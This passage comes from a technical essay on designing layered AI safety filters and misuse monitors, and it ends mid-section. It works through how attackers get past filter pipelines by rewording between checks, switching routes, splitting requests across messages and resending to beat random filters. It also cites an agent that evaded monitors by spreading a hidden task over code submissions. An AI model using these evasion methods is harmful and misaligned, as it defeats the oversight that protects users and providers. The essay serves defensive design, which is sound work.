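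A provider could send fake responses only when filters A, B and C all flag a request. If the filters' errors were independent, this would catch about 68 of the 100 fresh attacks in every million requests and send a fake to an honest user about once in two million requests. But an honest question that resembles an attack is likely to trigger several filters. If 10% of the honest requests that A wrongly refuses also triggered both B and C, about 500 honest users per million requests would receive a fake, far more than the number of attackers. A designer would have to measure this overlap on real traffic before considering such a scheme, and for medical or safety questions even a low rate of fakes sent to honest users might be unacceptable.

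### Whether to explain refusals

Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard in June 2026 and soon abandoned it. The original system card for Fable 5 described measures that would reduce the quality of the model's help, without telling the user, on requests to develop competing language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers protested, the company announced that it would visibly reroute such requests to Opus 4.8 and return a reason to API customers. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

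*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) criticizes the policy but fairly describes the case for secrecy, which is that a slightly degraded answer, or code with a subtle mistake, gives an automated attack no clear result to work from.

The essay's main objection is that secrecy also hides mistakes from the provider. People who see a refusal can complain about it, and according to the essay, these complaints have made Anthropic's filters more accurate. If users don't know a filter intervened, they can't report the error, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter is gradually covering more topics. Users may also start to suspect filtering behind every poor answer. That could be a large loss of trust for a safeguard that affects one request in several thousand.

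Secrecy may not work for long either. One commenter on the essay argues that a well-funded state would soon learn to recognise degraded answers and treat them as refusals. Another replies that this is hard for someone who has never seen the model's full ability. The visible version switched a third commenter to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a research paper, and the work was good enough that he wouldn't have known without the notice. His experience suggests that degradation can stay hidden, at least from honest users who aren't looking for it, and shows how a false alarm would go unreported.

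A provider can tell the user immediately that a filter stopped the request, name the general topic and offer an appeal. A reviewer can then give a fuller reason after looking at the request and the account. If the attacker in the running example had to wait a day for a review after every attempt, his 35 attempts would take more than a month. The filters might change in the meantime, and his repeated appeals would attract attention.

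If 1% of the honest users refused by A, B and C appealed, reviewers would receive about 250 appeals per million requests. That is a lot of work for a large service, but lowering the false-refusal rate would reduce the number of appeals in proportion. Reviewers can tell users which part of a request caused concern without naming the filter or giving its score. Verified customers, such as the security researchers in OpenAI's programme, could receive more detail sooner, if attackers can't easily get verified accounts.

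Waiting a day is still a burden for someone with an urgent and legitimate question. Visible rerouting makes the delay easier to accept, because the user gets an answer from the weaker model during the appeal.

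## Placing filters when attackers change their text or their route

After a refusal, an attacker can reword his request, but he may also have two other options that affect where a designer should put filters. Some services let users change a text after one filter has approved it and before the next filter reads it. Many also offer several ways to reach the same model, so an attacker who fails at one can try another.

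### Passing tests one at a time

Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a regulator who checks a bank's liquidity ratio and later its leverage ratio. The bank buys liquid assets before the liquidity check and gets rid of them before the leverage check, so it passes both without ever meeting both requirements at once. This wouldn't work if the regulator checked the two ratios together.

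*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the general form of this trick. A firm screens applicants with several tests. Each applicant is represented by a point whose coordinates are numbers such as years of experience and an exam score. Each test is linear, meaning it adds up these numbers with fixed weights and accepts the applicant if the total reaches a threshold. Before each test, the applicant can move her point, which takes effort equal to the distance moved. Moving changes only how she appears to the firm, so she is truly qualified only if her original point passes every test.

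In their example, an applicant starts at (0, 0) and faces two tests of her numbers u and v:

> Test 1: 4v − 3u ≥ 1
> Test 2: u ≥ 1

If the firm applies both tests at once, the nearest point that passes is (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from her starting point. If it applies them one after the other, she can move to (0, 0.25) for test 1 and then to (1, 0.25) for test 2, a total distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Her final point fails test 1 badly, but the firm doesn't apply test 1 again.

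Cohen and colleagues' formula for the lowest-cost path gives a slightly lower cost, 1.24. The applicant in their model knows every test in advance, so she is a best responder. In this example, she could do better than going straight to a point that passes every test even without that knowledge. If she always moved to the nearest point that passed the next test, her total cost would be 1.32. With many tests, however, this short-sighted strategy can have a far higher cost than going straight to a point that passes them all.

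The order of the tests now matters, which it didn't when all the filters read the same text. If test 2 came first, this applicant's total would go back up to 1.41. But that order helps other applicants, who start from different points, so it isn't a general remedy.

The saving can be as large as one likes. Consider another pair of tests:

> Test 3: u/30 + v ≥ 1
> Test 4: u/30 − v ≥ 1

Passing both tests at once from (0, 0) means moving 30 units, to (30, 0). Passing them in turn means moving 3 units in total, first to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1). If 3,000 replaced 30 in both tests, passing them at once would mean moving 3,000 units, but passing them in turn would still take only 3.

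The saving is so large because raising v makes test 3 easier to pass and test 4 harder. Cohen and colleagues prove that with two linear tests the saving disappears if moving straight towards passing one never takes the applicant further from passing the other. For longer sequences, they prove that it disappears if the tests are monotone, meaning that increasing any of the numbers never turns a pass into a fail. Real tests can break this condition. A higher income usually helps someone who wants a mortgage of $100,000, but a reported income of $3 million a year might look like fraud.

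A filter designer can ask whether a change that helps a text pass one filter tends to make another more likely to flag it. Similar changes probably work against two guard models with similar training, whereas a filter for dangerous subjects and one for strange wording may require opposite changes. Dissimilar filters are good at catching a single text, because few texts pass them all, but they also lose the most effectiveness when they read different versions of it.

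### Stricter tests or a final check

Cohen and colleagues propose making every test stricter. Suppose no applicant can afford changes that cost more than 1.3. The firm moves the boundary of each test by that distance:

> Test 1: 4v − 3u ≥ 7.5
> Test 2: u ≥ 2.3

The threshold of test 1 rises by 6.5 because moving one unit can raise 4v − 3u by up to 5. An unqualified applicant fails at least one of the original tests and would have to move more than 1.3 units to pass the stricter version of that test, so no unqualified applicant gets in, whether the firm applies the tests together or one after another.

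The stricter tests also stop qualified applicants unless those applicants improve their appearance too. An applicant at (1.3, 2.6) comfortably passes both original tests but neither of the stricter ones. Passing the stricter tests together would cost her 1.41, which is above her limit, while passing them one after the other would cost 1.24, which is within it. The firm does better with tests in sequence because it admits more qualified people and still admits nobody unqualified.

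Qiu and Shan corrected an error in the proof that the best fixed sequence is at least as good as the best joint test. Cohen and colleagues had claimed that moving each boundary by the same distance was optimal, but tilting a boundary sometimes admits more qualified people.

The apparent advantage of filters in sequence depends on honest people disguising themselves as well as dishonest ones. That is realistic for job applicants, who all polish their CVs, but most honest users of an AI model just send their question. If they don't rewrite it, they get through only when their text already passes every filter, which is equally likely in either arrangement. An attacker with a text that passes a joint check can use the same text at every stage of a sequence, so a sequence never makes the attack harder and may make it much easier. When honest users don't rewrite, a joint check is therefore at least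 as good as a sequence for any set of filters.

Qiu and Shan also consider applicants who really improve, for instance by studying. They prove that a joint test with the original thresholds is then ideal, because everyone who passes has become qualified. Similarly, a user who removes the dangerous part of a request has made it harmless, and the provider should be happy to accept it. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study people who take tests repeatedly and move up or down a series of levels. They show that if the tests get harder in small steps, genuine improvement can benefit people more than cheating in the long run, even when cheating takes less effort each time. This result might be useful to a provider that gives trusted customers wider access in stages, but it has little relevance to a stranger who needs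 one harmful answer.

Every filter should check the final version of the text, the one the model acts on or the user receives. This prevents what security engineers call a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed.

Suppose a service applies filters A, B and C to a document that the user can revise between filters. A checks the first draft, B checks a later one and C checks the final version. Because no filter rechecks the document after passing it, a revision can't undo an earlier pass, and a learning attacker needs an average of only 35 attempts, the same as an attacker who always keeps his progress. If A and B also check the final version, the average rises to about 105, assuming as before that each revision has an even chance of making each filter he has already passed reject the document.

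Running A and B again adds about 5 units per request, or 20%. It may also increase false refusals. If the filters' verdicts on different drafts were independent, the share of honest documents refused would rise from 2.48% to 3.9%, though the real increase would be smaller because drafts of one document are usually similar. The provider can avoid most of this increase by treating the early checks as warnings and refusing only on the final check. It could also drop the early checks, but then the model might do hours of work on a request that A would have stopped at the start.

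### Where AI services let the text change

An ordinary chat request doesn't fit the model of Cohen and colleagues. If filters A, B and C all check the same prompt, the attacker can't change it between them. He can revise it after a refusal, but the new version starts again at A, so he still has to find one text that passes all three. The effort needed to disguise a request is also hard to express as a distance, so ratios like 30 to 3 don't apply to text.

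The model fits better when a filter scans a file at upload and the user can edit the file before the language model reads it. It also fits when a harmful request is spread over several messages and the filter judges each one separately, as GuardChain does. In that case, the "final version" is the whole conversation, so a filter has to read the messages together.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this helps with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by using tools such as email. They started from 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had split into between 3 and 13 harmless-looking requests, and had a language model write out the full conversations. They then asked monitors, which were also language models, to give suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The results below come from monitors built on Google's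 Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor saw and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at a useful time, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |

The "useful time" runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the harmful goal. Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, but it leaves a reviewer with weaker evidence against the user.

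Judging actions mattered even more when the harmful instruction came from an email or web page that the agent read during a legitimate task. The monitor that judged the requests together couldn't keep false alarms below 10% at any threshold, while the monitor that judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of these attacks. Filters for an agent should therefore check each action just before the agent takes it, along with the conversation that led to it.

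A limit of 10% on false alarms is far too loose for a large provider. One language model also wrote all the agent's messages and invented the results of its tools. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their fixed collection doesn't show how well a monitor would work against an intentional adversary. They cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors shown more history still missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it.

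### Switching routes after a failure

A final check can cover every version of a text and still leave another route open. How a defender should divide effort among defences depends on whether attackers will react. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022), a paper on the physical security of buildings and other sites, considers both cases. The defender's aim is to catch as much contraband as possible if smugglers have fixed habits, and to maximise the worst-case chance of detection if they adapt.

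*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has several routes to the same target and can switch between them at any time. Each route is a chain of controls, such as a firewall, a password check and a virus scanner, and the attacker has to get past all of them in order. Each failed try lowers his chance of getting past that control, and after a set number of failures the control locks him out. If he returns to a route, he continues from where he left off.

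The defender decides how much time each try takes at each control. The delays must add up to a fixed total, because they bother honest users too. If the attacker succeeds after time t, his payoff is e^(−λt), where λ sets how quickly success loses value. An immediate success is worth 1 and a failed attack is worth 0. The defender tries to minimize this payoff.

In one of their examples, there are two routes with one control each, and every try takes the same time. On the top route, the attacker has an 80% chance of success on his first try and 60% on his second. On the bottom route, he gets one try, with a 70% chance. He starts at the top and, if he fails, switches to the bottom, where his chance is now higher. This gives him a 94% chance of succeeding within two tries, compared with 92% if he stayed at the top. If he fails at the bottom too, he returns to the top for his last try.

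In the earlier two-route example, the attacker switched because a refusal suggested where the strong filters were. Here he knows all the success chances from the start and switches because his failure has made the top route worse.

### A separate score for each route

With many routes and several controls on each, planning every possible sequence of tries is infeasible. Ling and colleagues estimate that the naive calculation for 100 routes with three controls each involves roughly 15^100 combinations. They avoid it with the Gittins index, a score that the attacker can compute for each route while ignoring the others. A theorem John Gittins published in 1979 shows that the attacker does best by always trying the route with the highest current score.

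The score is the size of the payment that would make the attacker indifferent between giving up and trying again. Take a control that he passes with probability p. If one try takes time ℓ, everything he gets afterwards is worth d = e^(−λℓ) times as much. After a successful try he reaches the target, worth 1, and after a failed one he takes the payment instead. The score therefore satisfies:

> score = d × p + d × (1 − p) × score,
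> which gives score = d × p / (1 − d × (1 − p))

This formula holds when a route has one control and the attacker's chance of success on it never rises after a failure. With d = 0.9, chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give scores of 0.878, 0.863 and 0.844, so the attacker tries the top route, then the bottom, then the top again.

The scores become more useful when routes have several controls, because an easy first control can lead to a very hard one. Suppose the attacker gets one try at each control:

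| Route | Chance at first control | Chance at second control | Score with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A greedy attacker always tries the control he is most likely to pass next, so he starts on route X. If he passes X's first control, his chance of passing the next control is 0.1 on X and 0.5 on Y, so he switches to Y. If the provider cuts him off after two tries, he can never reach the target. An attacker who follows the scores starts on Y and passes both of its controls with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. A defender who tested this system only against greedy attackers would think that a limit of two tries made it completely safe.

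Ling and colleagues prove that greedy attackers can do arbitrarily worse than the best attacker, and that a defence tuned to greedy attackers can be arbitrarily exploitable. No fixed safety margin can therefore make up for planning against the wrong kind of attacker. The same is true of planning against an attacker who never changes routes, since he can also do arbitrarily worse than the best attacker.

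The theorem about Gittins scores applies when success loses value at a steady rate or, equivalently, when the attacker faces a steady risk of detection. If the provider instead cuts attackers off after exactly N tries, the scores are still a good guide but may not give the best plan.

### Dividing the budget of delay

To find the best defence, Ling and colleagues use regret matching, a method that improves the division of the budget step by step:

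1. Divide the delay equally among all the controls.
2. Work out the attacker's best plan against this division.
3. Calculate how much a little more delay at each control would reduce his payoff.
4. Update each control's regret, which measures roughly how much better the defender would have done so far by putting the whole budget there.
5. Divide the budget in proportion to the positive regrets, and go back to step 2.

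At the end, the defender uses the average of all the divisions. This average approaches the best possible defence, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

For example, suppose route X has one control, route Y has two, and every try succeeds, so only the delays matter. Dividing the budget equally among the three controls puts a third of it on X, and the attacker takes X because it is quicker. The method then puts the whole budget on X, and the attacker switches to Y. With λ = 1, the next two divisions put 24% and then 48% of the budget on X. The best defence puts half on each route, because neither is then quicker for the attacker.

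The experiments used randomly generated routes with three controls each, and each control locked the attacker out after four failures. Ling and colleagues planned one defence against the best attacker and another against a greedy attacker. The table gives the attacker's average payoff with λ = 2, for controls at which each failure multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor:

| Number of routes | Planned for the best attacker, faces him | Planned for a greedy attacker, faces him | Planned for a greedy attacker, faces the best |
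|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

With eight routes, a defender who planned for a greedy attacker would expect to limit the attacker's payoff to 0.16, but the best attacker would get 0.70. Planning for the best attacker would have limited that payoff to 0.39. Across all 15 combinations of the number of routes and λ for this kind of control, planning for the best attacker cut his payoff by 17% to 62%. Even the best defence got worse as routes were added, because the same budget had to cover more of them.

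These percentages are averages over five runs with invented controls, so they won't apply to any real system. But the calculation is practical, taking 6 to 20 seconds on a laptop with exact formulas for step 3, compared with 10 to 15 minutes when the program estimated the effect of delay from simulated attacks.

### What the attacker knows and how he learns

The attacker and defender in this game both know every success probability, though in practice both have to estimate them. Ling and colleagues call this estimation one of the hardest parts of modelling security, but report that small errors in the probabilities made little difference in their tests.

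Some versions of the game can still describe a kind of learning. In one type of control, the chance of success after k failures is:

> b / (b + c + k)

With b = c = 1, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Someone who knew nothing about a control at the start would make the same estimates after failing k times. So the falling chances can represent an attacker who gradually realises that a route is hopeless.

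Models in which a failure never raises the attacker's chance of success can't represent an attacker who gets better at writing requests. If he learns enough from refusals, his chance of success on a route rises with each failure. Ling and colleagues show that he should never switch routes when each route has a single control and the chances never fall. The more he learns from refusals, therefore, the more reason he has to stay on a route and improve his requests instead of moving to another.

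The scores also require that a failure on one route leave the others unchanged. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) relax a related assumption in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* by letting routes branch and rejoin. They prove that a suitable score still gives the attacker his best plan, as long as completing any one branch gets him past a branching point. If he has to complete several branches, in any order, finding his best plan becomes NP-hard.

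In the main example, one route has a single control, which the attacker always gets past in 2.5 units of time. Another route starts with a control that the attacker always gets past in 1 unit. This first step is shared by 20 further controls, and the attacker needs to get past only one of them. The attacker can try each of the 20 once, and each try takes 0.1 units and works 10% of the time.

With λ = 1, an attacker who treats these as 20 separate routes, each with its own first control, stays with the slow, certain route and gets 0.082. An attacker who realises that he has to pass the shared control only once gets 0.177. A defender who also treated the routes as separate would underestimate what the attacker can get by more than half. He might also spread delay over the 20 later controls, when it would do more good at the shared control because it would slow all 20 branches.

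### Routes into an AI service

Tan et al. and Ling et al. write about computer networks, so applying their results to safety filters is only an analogy. A route might be a language, a file type or a product surface, such as a chat app or a coding tool. A control corresponds to a filter, and the delay at a control corresponds to whatever slows or deters the attacker on each try, such as a wait for review or the risk of losing an account.

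In the running example, suppose chat requests go through A, B and C, but uploaded files go through only A and C. A fresh attack passes with probability 0.001 in chat and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 as a file. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker succeeds at least once with probability 9.5% in chat and 63% with files. A fourth filter on chat would do nothing against an attacker who had noticed the difference and uploaded files instead. Adding B to the file route would lower the chance of success with files to 9.5%, the same as in chat.

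If 5% of honest requests involve files, running B on them adds about 0.2 units per request on average and raises the overall false-refusal rate by about 0.05 percentage points. Protecting a small route adds little overall because few honest people use it, and attackers are willing to use unpopular routes. A provider should therefore measure how well its filters work on each route separately, because an average over all traffic mostly reflects the busiest route and could easily hide a weak one.

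The false refusal rate can also be low on average but high for particular users. Suppose a provider refuses 10% of honest requests in a language that makes up 1% of its traffic. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Capping the false refusal rate for each route would prevent this, though the provider might then need a better filter for that language instead of a stricter threshold.

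The analogy is weakest where several routes share a filter. In the game, an attacker who fails at one route learns nothing about the others. If the same guard model screens requests in English and French, what an attacker learns from a refusal in English may help him in French, and a request that gets past the model in one language may work in the other. Sharing a filter also helps the defender, because one improvement to it can strengthen every route that uses it.

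## Randomising the order or the choice of filters

In the two-route example, a defender who could protect only one route did best by choosing it at random before every attempt. Within a single pipeline, a designer can also randomise the order of the filters, which filters run, or how strict their thresholds are. If a text must pass every filter, randomising the order doesn't change which texts the pipeline accepts. Randomising the choice of filters or their thresholds does change what gets through, often for the worse if the attacker can try again.

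### Random order

In Condon and colleagues' game, an adversary who wants to waste computing secretly picks the one filter that will stop an item. The defender then draws the filters' order at random, using probabilities that the adversary knows. The adversary tries to maximise the ratio of the computing used to what would have been needed if the stopping filter had run first. For instance, if C stops a request after A and B have run, the ratio is 25/20 = 1.25. The defender tries to minimise this ratio, so the game is zero-sum.

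Number the filters from the cheapest to the most expensive. With the best random order, the expected ratio is the largest value, over all k from 1 to n, of:

> 1 + (sum of cᵢcⱼ over all pairs i < j ≤ k) / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

The adversary can guarantee this value by choosing the stopping filter from the k cheapest, with probabilities proportional to the squares of their costs. If filter i runs before filter j, it adds cᵢ/cⱼ to the ratio when j is the stopping filter, which becomes cᵢcⱼ after weighting by cⱼ². Running j before i adds the same amount, so the defender gains nothing by changing the order. Condon and colleagues prove that some random order limits the adversary to this value.

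Random order helps most when all the filters cost the same. With n such filters, the expected ratio is (n + 1)/2, while any fixed order allows a ratio of n because the adversary picks whichever filter comes last. For three filters, the ratio is 2 with random order and 3 with a fixed order. For any set of costs, running the filters cheapest first gives a ratio at most twice that of the best random order.

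Filters A, B and C cost 1, 4 and 20 units, which leaves almost nothing to gain:

> best random order: 1 + (4 + 20 + 80)/(1 + 16 + 400) ≈ 1.249
> cheapest first: 1.25

The best randomisation uses the order A, B, C about 93.5% of the time, B, A, C about 6.2% and A, C, B about 0.3%. Running C early is rarely worthwhile because it costs much more than the other filters.

Even the small gain matters only against an attacker who wants to waste computing, and that attacker has an easier method. Condon and colleagues note that an adversary who only wanted to maximise total processing would let every item pass. The attacker can do this by sending ordinary questions, which also make the model write an answer.

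Randomising the order can slow an attacker slightly if refusals identify the filter, because a refusal from filter B no longer shows that the text passed filter A. But the attacker can resend the same text. If all six orders of the three filters are equally likely, a text that A would stop is refused by A at least a third of the time. Eight refusals in a row from the other filters would then happen at most 4% of the time, so after eight the attacker can be fairly sure that A would not stop the text. Making all refusals look the same hides more, and its protection doesn't depend on how often the attacker resends.

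### Random choice of filters

If the designer runs either B or C on each request, with equal probability, instead of running both, the average cost falls from about 24 units to 12, and false refusals fall from about 2% to 1%. But the share of fresh attack attempts that pass rises from 0.5% to 7.5%, the average of B's 10% and C's 5%. This is higher than if the designer ran C every time.

Retries make a random choice of filter even weaker relative to running both. When both run, a text gets through only if B and C both accept it, but when one is chosen at random for each try, an attacker can resend a text that either filter would accept until it gets through. If the filters err independently, 14.5% of fresh attack texts can pass at least one filter, 29 times as many as can pass both. A text that B accepts and C stops has a 50% chance of getting through on the first try and an 87.5% chance within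 three tries.

An attacker can get a text past a random filter by resending it unchanged, without learning anything about the defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the filter stops a text 90% of the time, ten tries have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the designer instead makes the random choice once and keeps it, the text has a 10% chance of passing, and resending it doesn't change the result.

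They tested this on randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version drew new noise for every prediction and the other reused the same noise. The version with new noise became less accurate as the attacker got more tries, even with the 100 noisy copies that the method's inventors used. The other version gave the same answer every time, so its accuracy stayed constant.

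A provider can limit the problem by drawing the filter once per account instead of once per request. A text that only B accepts then either always passes from a given account or never does. The attacker needs a new account for each draw, and with five accounts he has a 97% chance that at least one uses B. Drawing once per text is weaker, since he can get a new draw by adding a comma. A theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) suggests that fixing the randomness need not sacrifice much. It shows how to make a random classifier deterministic by fixing enough random draws in advance, with an error rate under attack closely related to the original's.

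### When the pipeline can't run every filter

Choosing a filter at random looks better when the designer lacks the resources to run both. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) criticises earlier research for ignoring such limits and for assuming that a classifier's decisions are never random.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers beats the better one. They assume an attacker who knows both classifiers and gets one try at each input. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of inputs on which he can fool each classifier. Let s be the share on which he can fool either one, but never both with the same change. Random choice helps if and only if s is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂. The best probabilities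 are then always 50/50, and the attacker succeeds on this share of inputs:

> (r₁ + r₂ − s)/2

For example, suppose an attacker can disguise 60% of harmful requests well enough to pass B and 50% well enough to pass C. For 30% of requests he can pass either filter but needs a different disguise for each, and for 15% a single disguise passes both. (These invented figures describe a well-informed attacker, so they are much higher than the rates for fresh attempts.) Since 30% is more than the 10-point difference between the filters, random choice helps on the first try:

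| Defence | Average cost | Attacker succeeds, 1 try | 2 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 4 units | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C alone | 20 units | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B or C, new draw each try | 12 units | 40% | 52.5% | 65% |
| B and C together | about 24 units | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the attacker has one try, choosing a filter at random is cheaper and safer than using C alone. With two tries it is less safe than C alone, and with many it is also less safe than B alone. Running both filters is far safer however many tries the attacker has.

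Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that when a defender randomises between two classifiers, the attacker's success rate cannot fall below half the higher individual rate or the full lower rate, whichever is smaller. This limit is hard to approach in practice, because changes that fool one classifier often fool the other.

### When a failed try is expensive

A random check can deter an attacker who loses something when it catches him. Suppose B runs on every request and C on a random share q. The attacker has a text that B accepts and C would stop. With V for the value of a success and k for the loss from a refusal, each try is worth this much to him on average:

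> (1 − q)V − qk

If C runs on half of all requests, he gives up only if k is larger than V. If C runs on a fifth of them, k must be more than four times V for him to give up. A company that risks losing its verified account may well have that much to lose, but someone who can open free accounts in a minute doesn't.

Random thresholds work in a similar way. Suppose a filter stops texts that score above 0.5. An attacker who knows this writes a request that scores 0.49 and gets an answer worth 10 to him. If the threshold is 0.3, he has to disguise the request more heavily, and the answer is worth only 6. If the filter uses each threshold half the time, the less disguised request is worth 5 on average and the more disguised one is still worth 6, so an attacker with one try sends the more disguised one. The random threshold limits him as much as a fixed threshold of 0.3 would, but adds only half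 as many false refusals to those that occur at 0.5.

Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, reached this result for systems that detect network intrusions. Random thresholds forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected losses. Lisý and colleagues argue that the usual method of picking the single threshold with the lowest expected cost is optimal only when no attacker is trying to avoid detection. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, found that the best classifier in their game also amounts to a random threshold.

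The benefit shrinks when the attacker faces no penalty for refusals. With two tries in the example, he sends the bolder request first, then the milder one if the first is refused, and averages 8. With many tries he gets close to 10, as if the threshold were always 0.5. A designer should draw only from thresholds that would each be acceptable alone, because a persistent attacker will eventually face the loosest.

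### When the attacker studies the filter first

Some attackers train a copy of a filter on its decisions and practise on the copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if the defender can efficiently train a type of classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the classifier's decisions can efficiently train an almost exact copy.

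Randomising between two classifiers prevents an exact copy. If the defender uses one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and they disagree on a share D of inputs, the best copy still errs on this share:

> D × (the smaller of p and 1 − p)

The error is largest when the choice is 50/50. Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on spam filters by training two classifiers on different features of the same emails. Randomising between them made copying less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the defender used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

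The defender's best choice depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker builds an input to fool one classifier. The input passes for certain if the defender uses that classifier, and otherwise with probability 1 − D. The defender should randomise 50/50, even if one classifier is much more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − D/2. In an indiscriminate attack, such as a mass spam campaign, the attacker affects many inputs without fitting each one to a classifier. Here the defender should usually stick to the more accurate classifier, because its accuracy matters more than hiding the choice.

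Someone trying to get a particular answer from a language model is closer to the targeted case. How much a 50/50 choice between B and C helps against this attacker depends on D, the share of texts on which they disagree. If D is 10%, the targeted attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li conclude, surprisingly, that better classifiers make the defender worse off after a targeted attack, because two accurate classifiers seldom disagree, but they don't recommend using inaccurate ones.

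Their model probably understates how often B and C disagree on attack texts, since it measures D on ordinary inputs. A text built to fool B is unusual, and C may well stop it. If B and C err independently, as in the running example, C stops 95% of the attack texts that B accepts, so a text that the attacker knows will pass B succeeds only 52.5% of the time. For similar guard models, the true rate is likely to be somewhere between this figure and the one their model gives. The attacker can also send the text again, which the model doesn't allow for, and a text that fools both classifiers will succeed every time.

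### Whether noise slows learning

Noise in a filter's decisions makes each answer less reliable, so an attacker needs more answers to learn the same thing. According to Lucas and colleagues, earlier research found that randomness helps defend image classifiers against attacks that send many queries. In safety filters, though, the noise can also help the attacker.

Suppose a filter stops every text that scores above 0.5. It always refuses two drafts that score 0.6 and 0.7, so the attacker can't tell which is closer to passing. If the designer adds random noise to the scores, the draft that scores 0.6 passes more often, and the attacker can identify it by counting how often each one passes. The attacker would have to send each draft about 200 times to distinguish reliably between pass rates of 10% and 20%. About 60 of those attempts would succeed, although the attacker needs only one success.

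Noise is more useful when a lucky pass helps the attacker little, for instance when they test harmless sentences to map a filter before one important attempt. A designer can also add noise that only makes the filter stricter, by sometimes refusing texts that score just below the threshold. Resending a text then can't get it through unless the original filter would have allowed it. The extra refusals mostly affect honest users, so this is hard to justify unless few honest requests score near the threshold.

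### Evidence from spam, malware and images

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) modelled a game in which the defender and the attacker both randomise. The defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, the attacker chooses one over altered messages, and a program searches for a Nash equilibrium. They tested the resulting classifier on spam and on PDF files containing malware, with thresholds set to flag 1% of legitimate items. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly and was allowed increasing numbers of changes.

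Rota Bulò and colleagues' classifier held up better than both a standard one and one trained on an earlier version of the game without randomness. But another method without randomness also became more robust. On spam, both that method and theirs spread their weight more evenly over the words in a message, so the attacker had to change more of them. They leave open how much of the gain comes from randomness. It could come mostly from training against simulated attacks, which a designer can do without making any decision random.

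Random defences for image classifiers have a more discouraging history. Lucas and colleagues describe one from 2018 that resized or otherwise altered each image at random before classifying it. It stopped the best attacks of the time, and its inventors credited the randomness. Attackers then defeated it by preparing for the whole range of random changes instead of just one, and other random defences failed in the same way.

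*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argues theoretically that some random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. The paper's method, which chose at random between two classifiers, kept 55% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 42% for the usual defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who report that two teams later broke the method, proved a theorem that explains the failure. Attackers could fool the method's second classifier on every image, and when classifiers are that unequal, the defender does at least as well by always using the better one.

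Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three image defences by reusing the same noise each time, then attacked both versions of each with full knowledge of the defence. Fixing the noise barely weakened two of them. The third, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a second model, kept 88% accuracy under attack with new noise each time but only 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns did as well as new noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection in all three defences came from something other than randomness, which is a little too strong, because some variation did help the third, although it needed very little.

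None of these experiments involved language-model filters, and an attacker can reword a prompt far more freely than he can alter an image without spoiling it. Choosing randomly between guard models would help only if they fail on different attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, and all ten did substantially worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, perhaps because its training data had included the benchmark prompts. Young didn't test random choice between the models, but if they all miss the same new attack, choosing one at random won't stop it.

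## Limiting attempts and updating the filters

Random choices are a weak defence mainly because an attacker can try again. A provider can limit how many refusals a user may receive, or change the filters before the attacker finishes learning about them.

### What a limit on refusals achieves

Suppose the provider closes an account at its 20th refusal, so that an attacker has 20 attempts per account. His chance of getting past filters A, B and C in that time depends on what the refusals show him:

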